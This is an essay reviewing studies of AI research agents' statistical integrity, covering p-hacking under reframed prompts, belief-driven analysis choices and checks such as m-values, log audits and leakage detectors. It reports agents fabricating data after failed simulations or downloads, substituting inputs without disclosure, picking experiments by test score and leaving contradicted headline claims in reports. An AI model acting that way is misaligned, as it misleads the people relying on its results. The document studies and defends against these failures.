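Agents sometimes refuse to search for a favourable result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026), Asher and colleagues tested whether agents would p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. They ran two agents on four published political science datasets with little or no effect, using eight prompts that combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 640 sessions.

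According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary wording and when the user explicitly asked for significant results, and they refused such direct requests as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents stopped refusing, searched systematically through specifications and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices open. A randomised experiment usually leaves few, because a simple comparison of the two groups is already valid, whereas comparing existing records requires deciding which differences between groups to adjust for.

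The wording probably worked because it resembles good practice. Careful analysts do report how high and how low an estimate could be under other reasonable analysis choices. The practice becomes abusive when someone then presents the upper end of that range as the result. The aggressive prompts in Bertran and colleagues' experiment similarly described the task as a stress test of how strongly the data could support the hypothesis. An agent's refusal of a crude request is therefore little protection against a user who phrases it well or sincerely believes that the search is legitimate.

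### When the prompt only states a belief

The belief stated in Alizadeh and colleagues' prompt didn't measurably change either agent's average estimate, which was about −0.008 standard deviations before and −0.007 after. A month later, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied the same immigration question in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* and reported that belief alone was enough to make agents' results diverge.

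Miao and colleagues gave each AI agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of two opposing beliefs and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could see all earlier results, and then chose one of the hundred to report. There were four questions, about immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria, and twenty agents worked from each belief on each question. On immigration, the average estimates of the two camps differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human researchers with opposing views. When they shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained between the agents' estimates.

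According to the logs, the two groups of agents got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged over later rounds, and the choice of the final report widened the gap further. In one pair of runs, both agents found a small negative association in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent read it as consistent evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had produced it, and added controls for them. Adding those controls is reasonable, but adding them only when the result is unwelcome biases the analysis.

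Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict:

- Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which is a smaller contrast.
- Their measure was the single estimate that each agent chose to report. An average over all the estimates in a run hides that last choice.
- They required ten rounds of search, each of which could respond to the results so far. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan first, and many of their specifications came from it.
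- The models were different, although Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Codex running GPT-5.4.

The forced search seems the most important of these, because the gap in Miao and colleagues' experiment was close to zero before the search began. If so, a passing remark about the expected answer does little harm in a single planned analysis but more harm in a long session where the agent keeps refining its model. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same agent the same belief with and without the repeated rounds of search.

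### Accurate models that gave way

None of these datasets has a known right answer, so when results shift between prompts, we can't tell which is closer to the truth. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated data on hospital prices before and after a merger. In the simulation, the merger eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and had no effect in three other departments, so the average final effect was 4.17%. The effect built up slowly, so a sound analysis that averages over the whole period after the merger gives about 2%.

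Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data under three prompts. The neutral version asked them to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wanted to show that they do, or wanted to show that they don't. With a second dataset that relabelled the hospitals as shops, this made 2,160 responses. Allen and Peterson measured ability as accuracy under the neutral prompt. They based their measure of integrity on how far the estimate fell when the user wanted to see no effect:

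(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate.

The score is the fraction by which a model reduces its estimate in response to the user's wish, so a drop from 2% to 0.5% scores 0.75 and no change scores zero. The models that were most accurate under neutral wording tended to reduce their estimates the most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all made large reductions, and the pattern was the same for the shops.

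Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model sees more ways to analyse the data and is better at guessing what the user hopes for. That may be right, but part of the trade-off could come from their measure, which counted every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. A model that correctly finds an increase of 2% is close to the boundary of statistical significance and can easily switch to "no effect", whereas one that wrongly finds 15% is much further from that boundary and so looks steadier. The measure also mixes the estimate with the verdict, which Alizadeh and colleagues separated. The steep falls may therefore be changes of verdict more than changes of calculation.

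A clause about what the user wanted to show was enough to make the best models of late 2025 understate a real effect in the data. This practical finding holds regardless of the trade-off. Newer models have since replaced them, and whether those are steadier is an open question.

### Facts and tone

Even if an agent's numbers are right, its description of them can mislead. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear, could change a report's factual claims or only its tone. Balani and Panda's own experiment tried to separate these effects. They gave a language model fixed summaries of results, so it had nothing to calculate, and used four different prompts to ask for an interpretation. Another language model compared each of the 480 responses with the correct interpretation. The table gives the percentage of responses with a wrong factual claim,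 then the percentage with a distorted tone.

| Results in the summary | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request to find support | Request to find fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Apparent effect with another cause | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| No effect, large sample | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| No clear effect, small sample | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

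The tone of the responses changed far more easily than their factual claims. The model almost never reported a false success because the user wanted good news, and only 5 of the 480 responses made a result look better than it was. In the small sample, the model under pressure to find support usually declined to claim an effect, but then erred in the opposite direction by calling the result a clean null. With only 24 observations, it couldn't distinguish a missing effect from an undetected one.

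The request to find fault distorted the model's account of a real effect much more. The model didn't dispute the numbers, but it treated the consistency of the results and the size of the sample as grounds for suspicion, and a reader would have concluded that there was probably no effect. Users who ask for brutal criticism to guard against an agent's optimism can therefore end up dismissing a real effect, as happened with the merger data, where the models found reasons to reject a true price increase.

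The percentages are less reliable than they look. Each row is based on a single summary, so the thirty responses show how the model reacts to that summary, not to real effects in general. The harsh prompt told the model to look only for weaknesses, so the model was following instructions when it responded harshly. Under that prompt, the judge also marked nearly every response to the real effect as both factually wrong and distorted only in tone, which the definitions don't allow. Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested, so nobody can tell whether the result applies to a current one.

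### The same prompt, different agents

The confirmatory prompt changed 16 of Claude Code's 20 verdicts but only two of Codex's, so no single figure describes how easily prompts sway agents. The effect can also vary within one model, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's uneven results in experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues showed. Alizadeh and colleagues found that a confirmatory prompt maintained or improved overall accuracy in SocSci-Repro-Bench, but accuracy on tasks with missing data fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex.

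The studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Neutral and mildly worded prompts usually had little effect on the average estimate. Larger shifts appeared in the estimate the agent chose to report, its verdict and its tone, all of which come after the calculations. Agents will therefore tend to seem less affected by the prompt in evaluations that cover only their regressions than in those that cover only their conclusions.

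### Defensible disagreement and selective reporting

Runs can disagree even when every agent makes defensible choices. Suppose twenty agents estimate how many extra visits a month the clinic's text-message reminders produced. One drops the two months with missing counts, and another fills them in. One subtracts a straight-line growth trend, and another compares each month with the same month a year earlier. If the estimates average 5 visits with a standard deviation of 4 between analyses, the answer depends on choices the data can't settle.

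Selective reporting starts from the same twenty analyses. Suppose that every estimate has a standard error of 4, so a typical one of 5 visits has a p-value of 0.21. The highest of twenty lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, as in the earlier example with twenty models, which here gives

5 + 1.87 × 4 = 12.5 visits,

with a p-value of about 0.002. The report that leads with this number can have correct code, sensible controls and an accurate description of its method. Its fault is in the nineteen analyses it leaves out.

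A reviewer who sees only the report has little chance of noticing the prompt's influence. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, 137 of the 160 reports passed an AI review for major methodological errors. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of them, and 31 passed by majority vote. These reviewers saw a summary of each analysis but not the code, and they agreed with each other only weakly, so some of the 31 may well have had errors. But the pass rates for opposing beliefs didn't differ significantly, so the review couldn't have removed the gap.

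Miao and colleagues propose detecting selection with the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If the clinic's estimates follow a normal distribution and only high ones count as extreme, the m-value for 12.5 visits is about 0.03. To estimate the m-value, agents run and log many plausible analyses. Unlike the p-value, which concerns chance in the data, the m-value concerns the choice of analysis.

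When Miao and colleagues applied this to the human teams in the immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution. Selection by the human researchers could explain the excess, but so could people's use of analyses that agents seldom try. A low m-value also does not prove an error, since the only correct analysis may come from an expert who knows about a flaw in the data.

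### Publishing every run

Bertran and colleagues want every AI-generated analysis to come with the spread of results from alternative analyses, and researchers to publish their exact prompts along with the code and data. Cost is no longer a serious obstacle. Each of Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a hundred runs on the clinic's reminders would cost about $170.

Publishing the prompts is the easier half to defend, because the agent's own report can't replace them. Bertran and colleagues' most aggressive prompt, for example, told the agent not to disclose its goal. In an interactive session, the record has to include every follow-up message, since a user can pressure the agent after its first answer.

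The spread between runs is useful mainly for finding which choices affect the result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever the team had left unstated. The estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices hardly mattered. If the estimates had scattered, comparing the runs would have shown which choice to justify or fix in advance. For the clinic, the differences might all come from how the agent removes growth, in which case the manager could ask a statistician about that step.

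If 80 of 100 runs find that the reminders worked, that does not mean there is an 80% probability that they did. All the runs use the same 72 months of data, so any chance variation in those months affects every run. Even if every run estimated exactly 5 visits, each estimate would still have a standard error of 4. The runs also share the AI model's tendencies. In the immigration study, half of the Claude Code runs used the same set of 13 countries, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Claude Code also tended to include two measures of immigration, the existing share and new arrivals, together in its main statistical model, which none of the 342 human specifications did. A different AI model would give a different spread of results, so runs from several models are more informative than more runs of one.

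Researchers can also select between whole sets of runs. Someone who dislikes the results of the first hundred runs can change the prompt, the model or the auditor's criteria and publish a second hundred instead. To prevent this, the researcher has to fix all of these and the number of runs beforehand, and publish the excluded runs as well. A third of the runs in Bertran and colleagues' study failed the audit, so changing the criteria could substantially change which runs remain.

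A hundred answers to the same question can be hard to interpret. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, states the problem as a question: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" A narrow spread on one side of zero is reassuring, provided the runs don't share an error like the one that lost 184 eyes in the hospital study. If the spread is wide, somebody still has to justify particular choices by argument rather than by counting runs.

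For forecasts, researchers can combine the record of all the runs with a test on held-out data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, does this for methods that merge several forecasts into one. Agents search independently, the program logs every specification they try, and the test comes after the search ends. The agents found methods that improved on the original study's benchmarks. The log shows how extensively they searched, and the test helps separate real improvements from methods that fit the sample by chance.

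## Audits of code and logs: invented data and selected scores

A log of every run also shows whether the numbers in a report came from real data. Suppose the clinic's manager asks the agent to add local temperatures to the model, and the download fails. In the finished report, the agent may say only that temperatures made the forecast 8% more accurate. But the log contains the error message, and the next script shows whether the agent got real temperatures another way or made them up.

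If the agent filled the column with typical temperatures for each month and said so in the report, that is disclosed simulation, which can be as reasonable as the disclosed gap filling described earlier. If it used those temperatures or random numbers but cited the weather service as its source, that is undisclosed substitution. Substituted data may be real, such as readings from a weather station in another city, but invented values are fabricated data. If the download worked but the script read Fahrenheit as Celsius, that is a simple error.

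An auditor can usually tell these cases apart by checking whether the model had received the error message and whether the report mentions the replacement. The log can also show runs that the agent discarded and accuracy measures that it computed but left out of the report.

### Tests on an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source programs that can take a research task from idea to finished paper without human help. They used each program's default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2 because Anthropic had deprecated the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how such programs can fail than of how often current ones do.

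Luo and colleagues invented a new task so that no model could have seen it before. The programs had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting a row of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The researchers built four tests around this task, one each for benchmark choice, leakage, misused metrics and selection after seeing the results.

To test how the programs chose benchmarks, the researchers offered 20 datasets under random five-letter names and asked each program to pick four. Each dataset had a best earlier score, which was higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any, regardless of how the researchers had shuffled them. When The AI Scientist v2 saw no scores, it chose evenly across five levels of difficulty, with 18% of its choices from the easiest level. When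 it saw the scores, that share rose to 47%. It may not have been trying to make its results look better, because the task was to beat the earlier score, and a high score is harder to beat. The instructions also included a question about how the chosen datasets suited the method's strengths, which encourages a favourable choice. In forecasting, an agent with thirty clinics to choose from could similarly favour easy cases by testing its model on the clinics with the steadiest numbers.

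To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a program that knew the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had used the test answers. Neither program looked at the answers in its 20 attempts. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded that limit in five runs, scoring 100% in three of them, because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Some of its papers didn't disclose this.

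Agent Laboratory replaced data in two runs without disclosing it. In one, it used only part of the data and scored 71%, just above the highest honest score of 70%. In the other, it created its own dataset, according to the log to work faster, and scored 66%. That score looked ordinary, so only the code and log revealed the problem. With real data, the highest honest score is unknown, so even the 71% would have gone unquestioned.

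To test the choice of metrics, the researchers defined two equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then added wrong labels that lowered one measure more than the other. Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on their order in the instructions. When the shape measure came first, the agent reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape score was the lower one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was higher in those runs, but three runs are too few to show a habit of selecting the better score.

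The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as the training loss. Its instructions were to report "metrics like" the two, which left some freedom. But a manager who asks for a MASE and gets the model's error on its training data can't tell whether the forecast is more accurate than repeating last year's figures.

### Choosing the winner by its test score

Both programs run several experiments and score them to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that their training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A program that ignores test scores would pick the same experiments as before. The table shows how often each program picked the best and the worst experiment, in 200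 choices per column.

| Training and validation scores of the chosen experiment | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst of five | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose, about half the time, the experiment that had the best test score but the worst scores on everything else. Its reported accuracy is therefore biased upward in the same way as the score of the best of twenty models in the earlier calculation. The bias would be smaller in ordinary use, where validation and test scores mostly agree.

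This is the most useful of the four findings because the cause lies in the design of the programs, whose scoring steps have access to the test results on any dataset. A developer could remove the problem by withholding those results until the choice is final.

### What a reviewer can detect

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model reviewer, a May 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find such faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

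| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, paper with code and logs | Faulty projects caught, with code and logs | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

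The reviewer did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. This was partly inevitable, because some faults were too rare in the programs' own output and the researchers planted them by hand. They planted leakage by editing the code and logs, which may have left no trace in the paper. Real leakage often leaves no trace there either, so the comparison is still a fair warning. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026), an article on data for AI agents in the Earth sciences, quotes 55% and 82% from the second version of the study. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but in both pairs the reviewer did much better with the code and logs.

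Even with all the material available, the reviewer raised many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 reports contained a fault, then at the overall rates in the table the reviewer would flag 78 of the faulty reports and 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. That could be good enough for choosing which reports a person should check, but not for rejecting any. The prompt for selection after seeing results may have lowered the score on that fault, because the printed version ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying mistake.

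A newer study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also found that a reviewer with access to the files did better than one without. Its reviewing agent could open every file and run code. On 50 research runs, the agent's labels agreed with those of human experts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 5, given only the transcript in a single request, scored 0.53. The reviewing agent also worked through a detailed checklist and had to cite evidence for each fault, so access to the files may explain only part of the gap.

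### How a failed simulation becomes a finished file

The clearest description of fabrication comes from *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which gave six agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to write the simulations from scratch and save the results as data files. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every result, so the graders had correct numbers for comparison. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers. The best, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for delivering what the instructions asked for and 21% for the accuracy of its data.

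In several tasks, Qiu and colleagues found the same sequence of events:

1. The agent writes plausible simulation code, which crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly.
2. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent fills the output file from a simplified formula, a hand-fitted curve or values typed into the script.
3. The file has the required format, so the task looks finished.

One task used the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating the states of chains of quantum particles. It starts with a warm-up and then improves the result by sweeping back and forth along the chain. The agent wrote most parts of the method, but its sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. Its figure scripts produced exponential decay curves with fixed decay constants instead of using the simulation's results. In several key figures, the data were wrong by orders of magnitude.

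The instructions had explicitly banned typed-in results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of early instructions during long sessions and increasingly produce whatever satisfies the required format. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, which they could have done by repeating the ban halfway through a session.

An auditor can detect this kind of fabrication without understanding quantum physics, by finding the line of code that wrote the output file and checking whether it used anything the simulation had computed.

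The clinic's agent could take the same path if its seasonal ARIMA model failed to converge. It might write twelve forecasts from the formula

537 + 1.25 × h + 95 × cos(2π(h − 1)/12),

where h is the number of months ahead, and call them ARIMA forecasts. This gives 633 visits for January and 451 for July, when the true figures were 650 and 468. Over the whole of year 6 the mean absolute error is about 12 visits, half that of the seasonal-naive forecast.

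A good score on held-out data therefore doesn't prove that the agent ran the model it names. If the three constants came only from the training years, the score is valid and the manager could use the forecasts. But any prediction intervals or p-values attributed to the ARIMA model would be invented, and rerunning the script with another year of data wouldn't change the constants.

### Random numbers after a failed download

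Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogue 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for climate and environmental data between 2023 and 2026. They don't name the language models. In two of the systems, agents that couldn't download climate-model output filled the missing variables with random numbers and gave them names that resembled real model output. In a related case, every route to a cloud archive failed, the last one at a payment page that no agent could pass, and the agent invented the data. A person noticed only when reading the final answer.

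The group's software now checks each script before running it and stops if it finds this use of random numbers. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that the rule has already been triggered. The rule needs careful limits, because multiple imputation and simulated prediction intervals also use random numbers. The group's list of patterns to flag also includes typed-in arrays of results, but checking for either pattern would miss the cosine formula above.

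In separate incidents during early development, agents produced synthetic climatologies and invented lookup tables, presented them with high confidence, and cited real datasets as the source. The group responded with a broader ban, which forbids synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its real source must now return an explicit failure that names what is missing. Under such a rule, the clinic's agent would report that it had no temperatures and make its forecast without them.

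Agents can also hide a missing input without inventing numbers. In another session, the requested climate data never arrived, and the agent wrote a fluent answer without any data. In a third, the system had selected ten climate models for a regional study, three of them for their high resolution. It later replaced those three with standard-resolution versions but still presented the result as coming from the ten selected models. The report footnoted smaller substitutions but not this one. All the data were real, so a search for random numbers or typed-in values would not have detected the change.

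Two agents disclosed workarounds in a log or code comment but not in their reports, which did little to help the people interpreting the results. One lost access to a high-resolution model and used another configuration. It recorded the change correctly, but only in its log, until someone audited the session. The other borrowed a land mask, which separates land from sea, from one of the climate models it was evaluating, and disclosed this only in a code comment.

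Logs can also be incomplete. One of the group's tools stored downloaded observations under a name that included the variable, years and region, but not the months. When an agent asked for all months, the tool returned a stored file that covered only June to August. The log message also omitted the months, so the agent could not notice the mistake, and the summer record became the baseline for comparing several climate models. This ordinary programming error would be serious for any seasonal forecast. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that every delivery of data should include a list of what the agent requested, what it received and what the system dropped.

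Kuznetsov and colleagues also recommend checking for problems such as physically impossible values while the code runs, and having agents built on other language models review the analysis by rerunning it instead of only discussing it. These are sensible responses to real incidents, but the paper doesn't measure how much they reduce fabrication. The closest evidence it cites is a study by Zhou and colleagues of seven hydrology tasks, in which restricting agents to validated tools raised the share solved at the first attempt from about 5% to 82%. An improvement that large is probably real, but seven tasks from one field are limited evidence that it would occur in other fields.

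### Reports that contradict their own runs

Invented data are the most alarming finding in such audits but not the most common. Fei and colleagues ran eight agents on 100 tasks, drawn mostly from recent papers, that required planning a study, carrying it out and writing it up. Their reviewing agent then searched all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. It found invented results, such as numbers for experiments that were never run, in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and with Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max.

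Mismatches between the method an agent reported and its code were far more frequent, occurring in 72% of runs. Fei and colleagues point out that the report and the code were usually in the same folder, so the agent could have found the mismatch by comparing its own files.

One example is a forecast of the energy load of heating and cooling systems. The agent split the data correctly by date and compared a simple, interpretable model with an LSTM, a type of neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the LSTM had an R-squared of only 0.076, so beating it proved very little. The agent recognised this and called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review section, but still left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract. It could have fixed the comparison by retraining the LSTM or by adding, in one line of code, a forecast that repeats the latest value.

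A reader could find that flaw without an audit by reading past the abstract. The reviewing agent judged that 82.5% of the 800 runs contained a serious problem that the agent under review had identified but left in its conclusions. An agent's self-review is therefore worth reading in full, since the agent may have stated the main objection there without changing its headline claim.

In another case, even the code would have been misleading without the record of what ran. The task was to search for a good way to correct errors in a quantum computer. The submitted program contained a real search, but it ran only if the user turned on a setting that was off by default. Otherwise the program returned a stored answer, as a comment in the code stated. That answer may well have come from a real search in an earlier session rather than being invented. But someone who skimmed the code would have seen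 a working search and assumed it had produced the result.

### What these audits can show about frequency

One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and a test like the one with reversed scores can identify its cause, but neither gives a failure rate for other agents and tasks. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the highest honest score in 5 of 20 runs, all on one invented task with old models. Even if those runs were a random sample of its work, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9% to 49%.

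Qiu and colleagues report fabrication in "several tasks" without giving a count, and they deliberately chose difficult simulations. The agents fabricated after their code failed, so fabrication should be less common on easier work. Fitting a standard seasonal model to 60 clean monthly values is much easier than reproducing a physics paper, so the clinic's risk is probably lower, though nobody has measured it. The risk would rise if the agent had to collect data from unreliable sources.

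Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against calculating rates from their catalogue. They included incidents they could trace to a record, and the early systems kept few logs, so readers can't tell from it whether fabrication is more common than other errors, such as reading coordinates in the wrong order, which one system did for more than two years.

The figures from Fei and colleagues come closest to rates, because every agent attempted the same 100 tasks. The gap between 3 and 36 is too large to be chance, but the low figure is less certain. If the reviewing agent wrongly flagged only 2% of sound runs, about two of the three cases would be false alarms. Fei and colleagues report its agreement with experts only for all kinds of failure combined, so its accuracy on invented results is unknown. They ran each task only once per agent, under fixed limits on time and text, and call their frequencies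 indicative.

Users who audit their own agent face the same problem with small samples. If the clinic checked 20 randomly chosen reports in full and found no invented values, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 3%, it would have to check about 100 reports and find none.

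## Checks before a forecast or statistic is used

Most users cannot audit every report in full, so they need quicker checks before they rely on a number. Of the methods described earlier, reading the log and banning synthetic fallbacks help guard against invented data, while the replay correction and shuffled-data checks help guard against chance findings. Other checks include looking for leakage in the code, judging the forecast from its plot, and having the analyst commit to a plan in advance. Researchers have measured how well some of these checks work, but not all.

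### Leakage checkers inside the agent

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google agent that builds machine-learning models and checks its own code for leakage. Before a script runs, the agent extracts the code that prepares the data. A language model then checks that code for leakage and rewrites it if necessary. In one example, a script filled in missing values with the median of the training and test data combined, and the rewritten version used only the training data.

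The only evidence that the checker matters is one case from a public competition. Without the checker, the agent's revisions raised its accuracy on validation data from 81.9% to 86.8%, but its accuracy on test data fell from 80.3% to 73.4% because it had built a feature from the outcome it was supposed to predict. The case shows how much damage such a leak can do, but the main text of the paper doesn't report what share of leaks the checker detects.

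The check requires extra language model calls for every script. It also covers only data preparation. MLE-STAR tries up to 16 refinements of each solution and keeps the one with the best validation score, which introduces a bias that correct data preparation doesn't remove.

### Static code detectors

A static detector is an ordinary program that analyses code without running it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang et al., 2022) describes one that traces how data move through a script and looks for three patterns: training rows that also appear in the test data, training and test data that are preprocessed together, and multi-test leakage, in which the analyst scores models repeatedly on the same test data and has no fresh data for a final score.

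Researchers labelled 100 public notebooks by hand and ran the detector on the 94 it could process. It raised 41 warnings, of which 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 real problems. A warning is therefore almost always worth acting on, but considerable doubt remains when the detector finds nothing. The analysis took an average of 3.2 seconds per notebook, so there is little reason to skip it.

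For forecasts, the detector probably misses more than that. It treats a split as correct unless it finds evidence otherwise, and none of its three patterns involves dates, so a random split of a time series would pass, as would a column of prescriptions from the month to be forecast. The detector supports scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch, but not the statistics packages that analysts normally use for exponential smoothing and ARIMA. It also can't detect that earlier versions of a notebook used the same test data. If an agent overwrites its script after each attempt, the final code would contain no trace of the earlier attempts.

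*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this detector into an extension for a popular code editor and adds automatic repairs. The researchers relied on the original accuracy figures instead of measuring their own, and three student volunteers tried the tool. The tool's repair for multi-test leakage inserts a placeholder for new test data, which the user still has to find. In the paper's example, the repaired code prepares the new data correctly but then scores the model on the unprepared version. Truong and colleagues warn that users may need to check repairs by hand.

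### Changing the future to see whether the past moves

Running the code can reveal leaks that are hard to find by reading it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a test for trading signals that changes all the data after a chosen date and recomputes the signal. If any signal value up to that date changes, the code has used later data. The test can expose obscure mistakes, such as a negative row number that makes Python read from the end of the table.

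The clinic can test its forecast the same way by changing the count for January of year 6. A forecast made in December must not change as a result. The forecast did change in the earlier example with the interpolated December value, so this test would have exposed the leak. The test needs one extra run per cut-off date. It must use a saved script with fixed random numbers, because an agent starting afresh may choose a different analysis for unrelated reasons.

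This kind of test can miss leaks if its dates are badly chosen. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes an experiment that planted four leaks in recorded runs of trading agents, including the next day's return and a four-hour time-zone error. The test caught all four leaks in the runs for 2020 and 2022, but missed three in all four runs for 2026. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and a leak that reaches one day ahead shows up only if the altered data begin right after a decision. In the 2026 runs, the altered data began on other days. A clinic that uses a rolling-origin evaluation should therefore run the test at every starting point, not only at the end of year 5.

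This test cannot rule out leakage from what a language model learned in training. Inspecting the code cannot rule it out either, as *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) points out.

### Language models as critics of forecasts

A large retailer makes too many forecasts for people to check each one. *The Forecast Critic* (Bhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could check them at Amazon's scale. The model receives a plot of the past values and the forecast, and judges whether the forecast is reasonable. It doesn't need the actual outcome, so it can check the forecast before anyone uses it.

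In the first of three experiments, the researchers made artificial series and spoiled half of the forecasts. They shifted them up or down, changed their slope, stretched or compressed them in time, or added random spikes. On 500 plots that mixed all four errors, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for one human expert. As in the data-cleaning tests, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged forecasts that are bad) with recall (the share of bad forecasts that the critic flags):

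F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Bhan and colleagues also calculated the score for recognising good forecasts and averaged the two scores. If a critic made the same number of mistakes of each kind, 0.88 would mean about 60 wrong judgements out of 500, and 0.97 would mean about 15.

Real forecasts are seldom bad half the time. If 50 of 1,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, the critic would raise 44 correct warnings and 114 false ones. The researchers had also kept only the worst three-quarters of the spoiled forecasts, so real errors may be harder to detect. The models detected wrong slopes well but were worse at detecting stretched or compressed seasonal patterns, which the expert found easy. At the clinic, the critic could therefore fail to flag a forecast whose winter peak drifts into spring.

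The second experiment added the dates of sales promotions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again had the best F1 score, 0.84. All the models did worst when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no rise for the next one. A retailer would most want to catch this mistake, which resembles TimesFM's failure to account for the Spring Festival.

The third experiment used 1,000 real product series and forecasts from Chronos, a pretrained model. At first the critics rejected the vast majority of the forecasts, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. The share they flagged then ranged from 2% for Llama 4 Maverick to almost 40% for Claude 4.0 Opus. The median error of flagged forecasts was 17% to 74% higher than for the others, depending on the critic. Some of this gap may come from series that are hard to predict, where the flagged forecast could still be the best available.

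These models are now old, and a newer one could do better, although in these experiments the newer Claude models did worse than the older one. The main limitation is that the critic sees only the plot, and reading plots more accurately wouldn't solve that. For the clinic, January forecasts of 635 and 645 look equally reasonable, and the plot doesn't show that the second used a value from the future.

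### Preregistering for a language model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration means publishing an analysis plan before the data exist, so that nobody can adjust the plan to the result. This protection is weaker when a researcher uses a language model to label text, because the researcher can rerun the labelling with new prompts until the answer looks right. In June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed a way to restore it:

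1. The researcher develops the prompts and settings on current models.
2. The researcher registers them, along with the statistical test and a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. That model produces the result to report.

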